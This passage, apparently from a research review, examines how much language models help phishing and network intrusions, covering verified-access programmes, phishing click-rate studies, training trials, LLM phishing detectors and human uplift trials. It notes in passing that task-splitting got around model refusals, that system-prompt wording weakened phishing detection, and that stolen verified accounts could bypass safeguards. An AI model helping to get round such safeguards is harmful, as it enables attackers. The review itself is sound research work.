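An individual applicant needs a paid plan and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations submit their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. An in-house red team must also provide evidence of the organisation's security programme and of the team's experience, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

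Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious intent. Safeguards for biology and other subjects also remain in place. Approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

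Anthropic learns much more from verification about who the tester is than about whether a particular test is authorised. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't describe checking that approval for every target. A person with Red Team Access could still lie about having a client's permission, though lying is riskier for them than for an anonymous user because Anthropic knows their organisation and can withdraw access.

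### Objections to verified access

Small defenders may struggle to qualify. Red Team Access requires an Enterprise or API plan. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. A lone tester without an accreditation or a credit therefore seems unlikely to qualify. Defense Access is open to individuals, but it doesn't cover penetration testing, and testing a client's systems requires a separate approval.

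Most everyday security work doesn't need approval, and Anthropic's enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they are outside the verification programme. In October, Anthropic also launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme for critical infrastructure (Anthropic (2026)). OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries. A hospital with no security team may well be better off with a vendor's help than with direct access to a model. A vendor's help is less useful to an independent tester, who needs to direct the work and may compete with those same vendors.

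Critics also object to how much discretion the companies have. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that US firms kept access while a European agency lost it, and argues that a private vendor now has practical power over a tool that matters to national security.

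Anthropic has since explained more of its criteria. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons for rejection, including difficulty confirming what an organisation does, the risk that a government could compel the organisation to share access, and work primarily for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Published criteria make decisions easier to challenge, but the company still applies them itself and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

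Governments can also restrict access. On June 12, 2026, a US order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore access to Fable until July 1. Defenders who rely on a restricted model can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

#### Stolen accounts and private data

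A criminal may steal an approved account, or an approved employee may misuse one. Verification makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves, since an attacker who couldn't get past Sol's refusals would have a strong reason to look for a GPT-5.6-Cyber login.

Developers respond with stricter account security. From September 1, OpenAI required all individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use login methods that resist phishing, carry out background checks on staff and replace the keys that software uses to reach Claude at least every seven days. Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins from December 15. These measures make accounts harder to steal, but they offer less protection if an intruder already controls an approved user's computer. They also can't stop a determined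 insider, so developers have to rely on monitoring.

That monitoring is one reason verification raises privacy concerns. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists in the Anthropic programme as accepting closer surveillance in return for access without filters. This slightly overstates the access, since approved users still meet some filters. By default, participants must accept data retention and human review of conversations that automated systems flag. A tester's conversations may contain details of a client's unfixed weaknesses, so a leak could harm the client as well as the tester.

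Anthropic says it needs the data to detect misuse. It exempts some organisations from retention and is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. That would reduce the amount of sensitive material Anthropic holds, but the system isn't generally available yet, and a freelance researcher may not have such infrastructure.

#### Attackers who use other models

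Verified access, classifiers and account monitoring don't affect an attacker who uses an unrestricted model from elsewhere. OpenAI accepts much of this objection. It expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread beyond a few American companies, and notes that criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier systems. It concludes that developers should get strong models to trusted defenders before attackers catch up.

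Safeguards still hinder such attackers when the other models available to them are less capable. For this reason, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If a rival releases an unrestricted model that can find them, blocking Fable no longer protects much and mainly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic would therefore have to keep adjusting what it blocks as other models, including open-weight ones, improve.

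## What language models add to phishing

Researchers can measure uplift more directly for phishing than for most attacks, because they can send harmless imitations to real people and count the clicks. Their results depend heavily on the baseline they choose.

### One experiment with two baselines

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) studied spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to its recipient. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. The participants expected targeted marketing emails.

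The control group received a lightly edited spam email about a research workshop. The researchers, acting as the human experts, wrote the second group's email using published advice on persuasion. For the third group, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an individual email. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but two of the researchers checked them and sometimes corrected them.

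| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% |

These are the group sizes that fit the published percentages, although one passage in the paper swaps the sizes of the two AI groups.

The automated emails did 42 percentage points better than generic spam and no better than the experts' email. Both comparisons measure uplift and rely on the same 26 people. A fraudster who would otherwise have sent spam gains a lot from the model, while one who already writes as well as these experts gains nothing per email.

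The tie with the experts is much less certain than it looks, because the groups were so small. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two click rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

With both rates near 54% and groups of 24 and 26 people, the margin of error is about 28 points, so the AI's emails could be anywhere from 28 points worse than the experts' to 28 points better. The team would have needed about 390 people in each group to reliably detect a 10-point difference. The advantage over spam is more certain, at 42 points, plus or minus 23.

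Everyone in the expert group got the same email, while the AI wrote a new one for each person, so the experiment doesn't show how well an expert could do with the same research on each target. A formatting mistake also turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the tie between the expert and AI emails depends heavily on a handful of people.

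The team first released these results in December 2024, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the models are now more than two years old. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, had 112 participants and found click rates of 30 to 44% for GPT-4's emails and 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set method. Differences in the participants or the emails probably explain much of why AI appears to have caught up with experts in about a year. The human rate fell by 15 to 25 points between the two experiments, while the AI rate rose by only 10 to 24, and human skill presumably didn't decline that much in that time.

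### Where the fiftyfold profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues also claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. Their model works out an attacker's profit per hour:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost per email) − hourly wage

The payoff is $136 per successful attack, based on industry estimates. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money. The team found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. The wage is what the attacker could earn in an honest job, either $34.55 an hour in the United States or a global average of $2.25. They assumed an expert spends 30 minutes on each email and an attacker with the AI tool spends one minute.

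The first two rows below use the team's assumptions, with the median conversion rate and the global wage. The third uses the same figures but divides the expert's 30 minutes among the 24 people who received the email.

| Method | Emails per hour | Income after sending costs | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 30 minutes per email | 2 | $3.44 | $1.19 |
| Automated AI, one minute per email | 60 | $100 | $98 |
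| Expert, 30 minutes shared by 24 recipients | 48 | $83 | $80 |

Each email earns almost the same amount in every row, so nearly all of AI's advantage comes from sending more emails, which is a clear case of throughput uplift.

In the first two rows, AI brings in 29 times as much income as the expert but 82 times as much profit, because the wage uses up most of the income the expert brings in. With the highest conversion rate, the profit ratio is 36. The paper doesn't show how the team calculated its ratio of 50, and the ratio is unstable when the smaller profit is close to zero.

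The third row shows that the result depends heavily on how the 30 minutes are counted. The experts wrote one email for the whole group, and if their writing time is counted only once, AI's advantage shrinks to about 1.2 times. Heiding and colleagues reasonably reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. AI may therefore save little time for an attacker who targets a single university department, but it could save a lot for one who targets thousands of strangers.

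The model leaves out the work of turning a click into money. That work takes time however the email was written, so including it would narrow the gap. In a separate calculation, building the tool takes 260 hours and costs $16,120. At the global wage, an attacker would need to target 2,832 people to recover that cost with the highest conversion rate and 45,860 with the lowest.

### A trial without a comparison email

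Heiding and Lermen, who tested models' refusals, also sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link in at least one. The researchers describe these people as compromised, although the link led only to a page explaining the study.

This result is evidence that AI-written phishing can work on older people, and it may understate the risk, since the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody received an ordinary scam email for comparison. The AI would have added 9 points to the click rate if an ordinary email had fooled 2% of a similar group, but nothing if it had also fooled 11%.

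The generic spam in the 101-person experiment got a similar click rate, 12%, but it isn't a suitable comparison because those participants were mostly students and researchers, and each received only one email. The sample of older people was also small, at 108 volunteers, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

### A larger test at a German university

The best recent evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. It was part of the university's regular phishing training. The researchers' program searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a personalised email, without human help. The researchers compared these emails with two generic ones, one written by GPT-4o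 and one by a person. A senior security researcher also wrote personalised emails to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each.

The AI-personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, describes this as 2.4 times the generic rate, and the paper says personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect because the program could personalise emails only for people with information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less often.

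The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Information online | AI-personalised | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Extensive | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Across the first three rows, the average click rate is about 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones. Personalisation therefore raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points, to about 1.8 times the generic rate. Each generic figure in those rows comes from at most about 100 people, so it is imprecise.

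Personalisation hardly helped with the people who had the most information online. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models worked from long profiles, their emails drifted away from the personal details. A stronger model might make better use of the same information.

The human-written personalised emails did much better than the others, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, or 24.2%. Because the group was small, the true rate is probably between 17% and 34%. An attacker who could write like that researcher would get worse emails by switching to this program. This conflicts with the tie in the 101-person experiment, but the two experiments used very different models. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because they assumed a cautious attacker would avoid commercial services. Their result is a poor guide to what the strongest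 models of late 2026 could do.

These weaker emails cost only about 3 cents each, so at a 10% click rate an attacker would pay about 30 cents per click. The human researcher needed about 29 minutes of writing per click, which would cost about $1.10 at the global wage that Heiding and colleagues use and about $17 at the US wage. On these figures, AI made each click between 4 and 55 times cheaper, not counting the cost of building the program. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-generated phishing, also reports that personalised AI-generated messages took 96% less time to produce than human-written ones.

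The most relevant baseline depends on what attackers already do. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, nearly all phishing emails are generic, and the people who send them could use AI to get more clicks per email. For the few groups that already tailor emails by hand, AI would mainly make it possible to reach more people.

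AI seems to add little to the click rate when everyone gets the same message and the alternative is a competent human writer. In the German experiment, the two generic emails had similar click rates. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written lateral phishing emails, which appear to come from inside the organisation, with ones by communications professionals at another large university. The AI's emails worked as well as the professionals' and sometimes better.

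Some newer studies measure how convincing people find phishing emails, which is easier than counting clicks but less informative. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written spear-phishing emails less suspicious than real phishing samples, and the more personalised an AI email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. People may treat an email differently at work than in a study. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on which workplace details make such emails believable, warns that it recorded whether participants said they intended to open a link, not whether they clicked one.

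### Whether phishing training works

How much defenders lose when a model refuses to write emails for phishing simulations depends partly on whether the simulations work as training, and results from the largest trials are discouraging.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. They randomly assigned about 6,000 people to lecture videos with a quiz, another 6,000 to the same videos with interactive exercises, and 462 to no training until after the study. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones. If training had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as those between the groups about 45% of the time.

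Because the control group was small, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points, so training could have lowered the click rate by up to about 2 points, or a fifth of all clicks. Rozema and Davis also found signs that training helped more with hard emails than with easy ones. But training appeared to increase clicks on the easy emails, an odd result that suggests chance played a part, and only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email.

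Other trials tested embedded training, which gives people a short lesson as soon as they fall for a simulated email. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a randomised trial that sent ten simulated campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). The improvement was only 1.7 percent (heise online, *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*). The researchers concluded that training in its common forms is "unlikely to offer significant practical value" (quoted in UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*). *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, found that embedded training didn't help and could even make people more susceptible.

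Some evidence points the other way. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a programme of repeated simulations with immediate feedback for 12 months and reported a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. A fall over time is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the emails and the staff change too. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 15.0% of people clicked on hard emails and 7.0% on easy ones, so switching from hard emails to easy ones would have cut clicks by 53% even if nobody had learned anything.

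The design of the lesson may also matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the team estimates that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

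Lessons that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed this effect. Lessons that pointed out the warning signs in the email made the effect slightly worse. The university didn't assign the lessons at random to individual employees, so these results are promising but don't prove that changing the lessons would help. Everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

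Simulations can be useful even if they don't reduce clicks, because they let an organisation measure how quickly its staff report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly, with a manageable workload, and that people kept reporting over long periods. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 17 email templates were both reported and clicked on, and 9 of them were reported before anyone clicked. Training didn't significantly improve this.

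For that purpose, the test emails need to resemble real attacks, because a company that sends only easy ones can get a misleadingly low click rate. Trainers can usually get generic emails without a language model. Rozema and Davis, for instance, took all 19 of their templates from a training vendor's library. A model adds more when the trainer wants a different, realistic email for each employee. Czybik and colleagues recommend that awareness training cover personalised phishing, but it is still unclear whether such practice would protect people. Rozema and Davis list this as a question for future research, since AI-written emails often lack the errors that training teaches people to look for.

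### Language models as phishing detectors

Models may help defenders more by catching phishing emails than by writing them, since existing filters could be much better. When Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their phishing emails against the university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system, it flagged only one.

Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The team's own AI tool had written 301 of the phishing emails, which limits how far the detection rate generalizes. All ten of Claude's misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from other sources, of which it caught 81%. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Detection also depends on the model, since GPT-4o caught only 15% of the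 AI-written emails that the team had sent to real people, while Claude caught all of them.

The model's instructions can matter even more. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports 220,000 tests of 11 models on synthetic emails, using ten sets of instructions. GPT-4o mini missed fewer than 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97% when told to put efficiency first. A company that sets up an AI assistant to clear its inbox quickly could therefore lose much of its phishing protection without realising it.

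With the best instructions, the models caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate ones. Those instructions relied heavily on one clue that attackers can control, and when attackers adapted to it, the models missed up to half of the phishing emails they had caught before. Litvak suggests giving the models outside information to check, such as the age of a web address.

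Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, most of the detector's warnings would also be wrong, because most email is legitimate. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of emails are phishing. At that rate, out of 10,000 emails, the detector would catch about 94 of the 100 phishing emails but also flag 376 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Employees might learn to ignore warnings that are wrong four times out of five.

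Heiding and colleagues estimate that newer models can screen 1,000 emails for between $3 and $9. They conclude that screening already pays for itself in some circumstances, but they leave out the cost of false alarms. Running the model on all 10,000 emails costs between $34 and $89. Checking the 376 emails it wrongly flagged would add about $220, if each took an employee one minute at the average US wage.

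## What language models add for people attempting intrusions

Breaking into a network takes many steps, often over hours or days, while a phishing email succeeds or fails with one click. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack real companies, so to measure what a model adds to an intrusion, they build practice systems with deliberate weaknesses. They let some people use a model and others work without one, then compare how far each group gets.

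### How a human uplift trial works

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 specialists who run these experiments, known as human uplift studies. They call the name a misnomer because some of the studies find that people do no better with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "human uplift study" as a main term, partly because the term doesn't specify how researchers ran the study or what they measured.

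A trial of professional penetration testers can't show how much a model would help a beginner, so researchers sort volunteers by skill and report on each group separately. In most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, researchers recruited people who were easy to reach, through partner organisations or social media. These volunteers may be as skilled as a novice criminal but have much less reason to persevere.

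The researchers then decide at random who gets the model. If participants chose, the most motivated might all choose it, and the researchers couldn't separate the model's effect from that of motivation. Randomizing within each skill level also keeps experienced people from ending up mostly in one group by chance.

A language model's measured benefit depends on which tools the control group may use. Usually its members may search the web but not use a language model. That rule has become hard to enforce because chatbots are so easy to access. Cheating makes the model look less useful than it is. If AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the measured gain falls to 15 points. Participants also know which group they are in, and those without AI may give up sooner because they feel disadvantaged.

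Researchers often link the tasks so that solving each one makes the next possible, as in a real intrusion. One specialist running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a big worry was whether the practice environment was realistic enough. Often nobody monitors a practice network, so a person who completes the exercise might have set off an alarm in a real company.

Researchers can count how many people finish the whole attack, count how many steps each person completes, or measure how long the work takes. Counting finished attacks comes closest to measuring real harm, but it treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who failed at the first. Counting steps gets more information from a small sample, although a person who completes four steps out of five may have stolen nothing.

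The analysis compares everyone assigned to the model, including people who barely used it, with everyone assigned to the control group. It estimates the difference between the groups and gives a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for that difference. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the interval excludes zero.

The margin of error is often wide. The 16 studies in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people split evenly into two groups and success rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 19 percentage points either way.

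### RAND's trial for the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run an uplift trial focused on lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave only half of them AI tools. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

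The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a complete operation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. They therefore had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves.

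Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, people with AI did somewhat better, and novices gained more than participants with a technical background.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

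Aguirre and colleagues found that the differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. They describe the result as limited evidence of uplift.

#### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

A trial of this size could easily miss a fairly large effect, so its finding of no significant uplift doesn't show that AI didn't help. Many readers would still draw that conclusion from a headline that reported the finding accurately.

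Suppose, for illustration, that half of the participants were novices. About 39 novices would then have had AI and 39 would not, and an 18-point gap would amount to about seven people. If success rates are near 50%, the formula used earlier for click rates gives:

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39) + (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39)] ≈ 0.22

The estimated gain is 18 points with a margin of error of 22, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. The result is "not significant" because that range includes zero, but a gain of 36 points, twice the estimate, fits the data as well as zero does.

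The table shows how often trials of different sizes would produce a significant result if AI really raised the success rate by 18 points, from 41% to 59%.

| Novices in each group | Margin of error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 21% |
| 39 | 22 points | 37% |
| 78 | 16 points | 63% |
| 117 | 13 points | 80% |
| 200 | 10 points | 96% |

With 39 novices in each group, the researchers would miss the effect almost two times out of three. They would need about three times as many people to have an 80% chance of finding it.

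These figures depend on the success rate as well as the number of people. If 10% of novices succeeded without AI and 28% with it, the margin would shrink to 17 points, so the same 18-point gain would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

The same uncertainty is a reason for caution about the 18-point estimate. The researchers compared two kinds of participant on three chains, and the largest of several imprecise estimates tends to be too high. The claim that novices gain more than technical people is even less certain. With the same assumed group sizes, the 13-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 31 points.

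On the harder chains, where nearly everyone fails, the two groups look alike, but a small trial can't rule out rare successes that would matter a good deal outside the trial. If AI enabled one person in fifty to complete a difficult attack, we would expect only one or two successes among the 78 or so people who had it, with about a one-in-five chance of seeing none. Among thousands of would-be attackers, the same rate would produce dozens who could complete the attack.

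The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. If 2025 chatbots had enabled most novices to carry out a difficult intrusion in a day, a sample of this size would have shown it clearly.

#### Early steps, speed and refusals

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to help with carrying out every step. They think the model gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going.

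This sort of help could increase the number of attackers, and so the number of attempts, even if it hardly changed how often each attempt succeeded. A beginner who would have given up within half an hour might instead keep trying all day. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to focus on not enabling new attackers.

The speed figures are harder to interpret than the completion figures because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable but doesn't guarantee that the finishers are. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI would be less skilled on average than those without it, and the 2.2 figure would understate the gain in speed. An attacker who gets twice as much done in a day benefits even if AI doesn't increase the number of attackers who succeed.

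Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. That is about 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI. The share of people who were refused isn't directly comparable with the 12.2% refusal rate in the student defence competition, which is a share of requests. If a model refuses 5% of requests at random, about half of the people who send 14 requests will get at least one refusal.

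The participants were in a real exercise, so these refusals obstructed people who could truthfully have said they were practising. An attacker who falsely said the same would presumably have met similar refusals. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made participants less efficient. Their estimates therefore measure what a person gains from a model that sometimes refuses, and an equally capable model without refusal training might have helped more. No group in the trial used such a model, so the trial can't show how much the refusals reduced uplift.

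### Meta's trial in 2024

Meta had run a similar test two years earlier, before it released Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. They found that people did not complete significantly more of an attack with the model than with a search engine, and that novices benefited only marginally.

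The design was weaker than RAND's. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), every volunteer first attempted one challenge with the internet alone, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Comparing people with themselves largely cancels out differences in talent. But everyone used the model second, so its effect is mixed up with the effects of practice, tiredness and the change of challenge.

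Suppose practice raised the success rate by 10 points and the second challenge was hard enough to lower it by 15. A model that added 5 points would then appear to add nothing. Meta could have avoided this by giving half of the volunteers the model first and varying which challenge they attempted with it.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only large effects, because success rates varied so much between people and so many other factors could have interfered. Their result is decent evidence that a good chatbot in the summer of 2024 did not greatly improve people's hacking ability. It is very weak evidence about smaller gains, and no evidence about models two years newer.

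### Counting steps instead of finished attacks

A third trial did find a significant gain, though on a more lenient measure. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied the least skilled attackers, known as script kiddies, who rely on other people's code. The eight tasks covered five of the goals in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The researchers broke each task into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible.

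Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some using code written by mid-2025 language models and the rest using only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis compared the groups task by task. It estimated that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks, which is plausible, since both analyses favored the group with the code. The first result is still only moderately strong, because its interval includes advantages as small as about a sixth of a step, which few attackers would notice.

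These findings fit RAND's better than the headlines suggest. Models may help people get a step further through an attack without helping them finish it, which would show up as uplift in a trial that counts steps but not in one that counts finished attacks. The extra step matters a lot to an intruder if it leads from preparation to a working foothold, but little if it only leads from one kind of preparation to another.

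Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants gained most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of that gain may be due to chance. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, the bottom of the ranking would include some who were merely unlucky and would tend to do better next time whatever tools they had.

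Che and colleagues tested ten models and found that the models rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even though they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most of the models wrote complete, working code. An attacker who splits up a job this way may not need to claim that it is for security training.

### A large competition without random assignment

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells security training, collected data on many more people during a 72-hour capture-the-flag competition in November 2025. The competition had 36 challenges. Some teams used AI agents under human supervision, and others were human-only. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of the 120 AI-assisted teams completed at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams.

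The 27-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is only about 9 points. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls the results perhaps the largest controlled dataset of their kind, but teams chose whether to use AI instead of being randomly assigned. A team that makes the effort to connect an agent to a competition platform may well be more experienced or more determined than one that signs up out of curiosity. The estimate may therefore be badly biased, even though it is more precise than RAND's, which compares the two groups fairly.

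Across the whole field, AI-assisted teams had a 3.2-fold advantage in solving challenges, but this fell to 1.7-fold in the top 5%, where casual entrants drop out of both groups. The best human-only team also beat the best AI-assisted one. These results suggest that differences between entrants contributed to the overall advantage. The smaller advantage at the top could equally mean that AI helps experts less, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

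The advantage also varied with difficulty. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports an advantage of 3.89 times on medium challenges and 2.97 times on hard ones, as well as three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. The company concludes that organisations still need skilled people, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it trains them.

#### Do beginners or experts gain more?

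The competition seems to contradict the trials on who gains most from AI. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, while elite teams with AI worked about four times as fast. In the trials, RAND and Che et al. found signs that the least skilled people gained most.

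The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because Hack The Box appears to have graded teams largely by their position in the competition. Beginners whose AI worked well would have moved up into a higher band, so the AI-assisted teams left near the bottom are the ones it didn't help much. The comparison therefore can't show what AI does for beginners in general. A trial that measures skill before participants use the model avoids this problem.

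Skill with AI is also different from skill in security. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, at a 24-hour university competition with 17 newly written challenges. They gave everyone an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 of the messages exchanged with it. Some people who knew little about security but had already used AI for security tasks reached competitive scores. People with moderate security knowledge but little AI experience solved few challenges.

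Poor instructions often limited participants more than the model's ability did. Experts supplied technical details, while novices tended to send vague requests and then repeat them, hoping for a better answer. Several participants named refusals as the most frustrating part of using AI, but Tang and colleagues found that autonomous agents working on the same challenges did not have the same problem with refusals. This suggests that the way people asked caused some of the refusals.

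The study can't measure uplift because it had no control group without AI, and splitting 41 people by two kinds of expertise leaves only a handful in each category. It does suggest why trials of similar models could produce different results. A trial of people who have hardly used a chatbot will find less uplift than a trial of people who use one every day, even if both groups know equally little about hacking. Criminals can also practise for much longer than volunteers. The amateur who breached 14 companies ran more than 1,000 sessions, while RAND's participants had eight hours.

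### Written answers and practical work

All of these trials had people perform tasks, which is slower and more expensive than testing whether they can answer questions about those tasks. Two recent studies in biology show how much the choice of test can matter.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of written biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours, and compared those who had language models with those who had only the internet. A table of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 57 novices in this study and reports that models made them 4.16 times as accurate. That is a large gain from any starting point, but the ratio should be read alongside the starting accuracy, since a rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% would both produce it.

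*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Four of the novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with the internet alone (6.6%).

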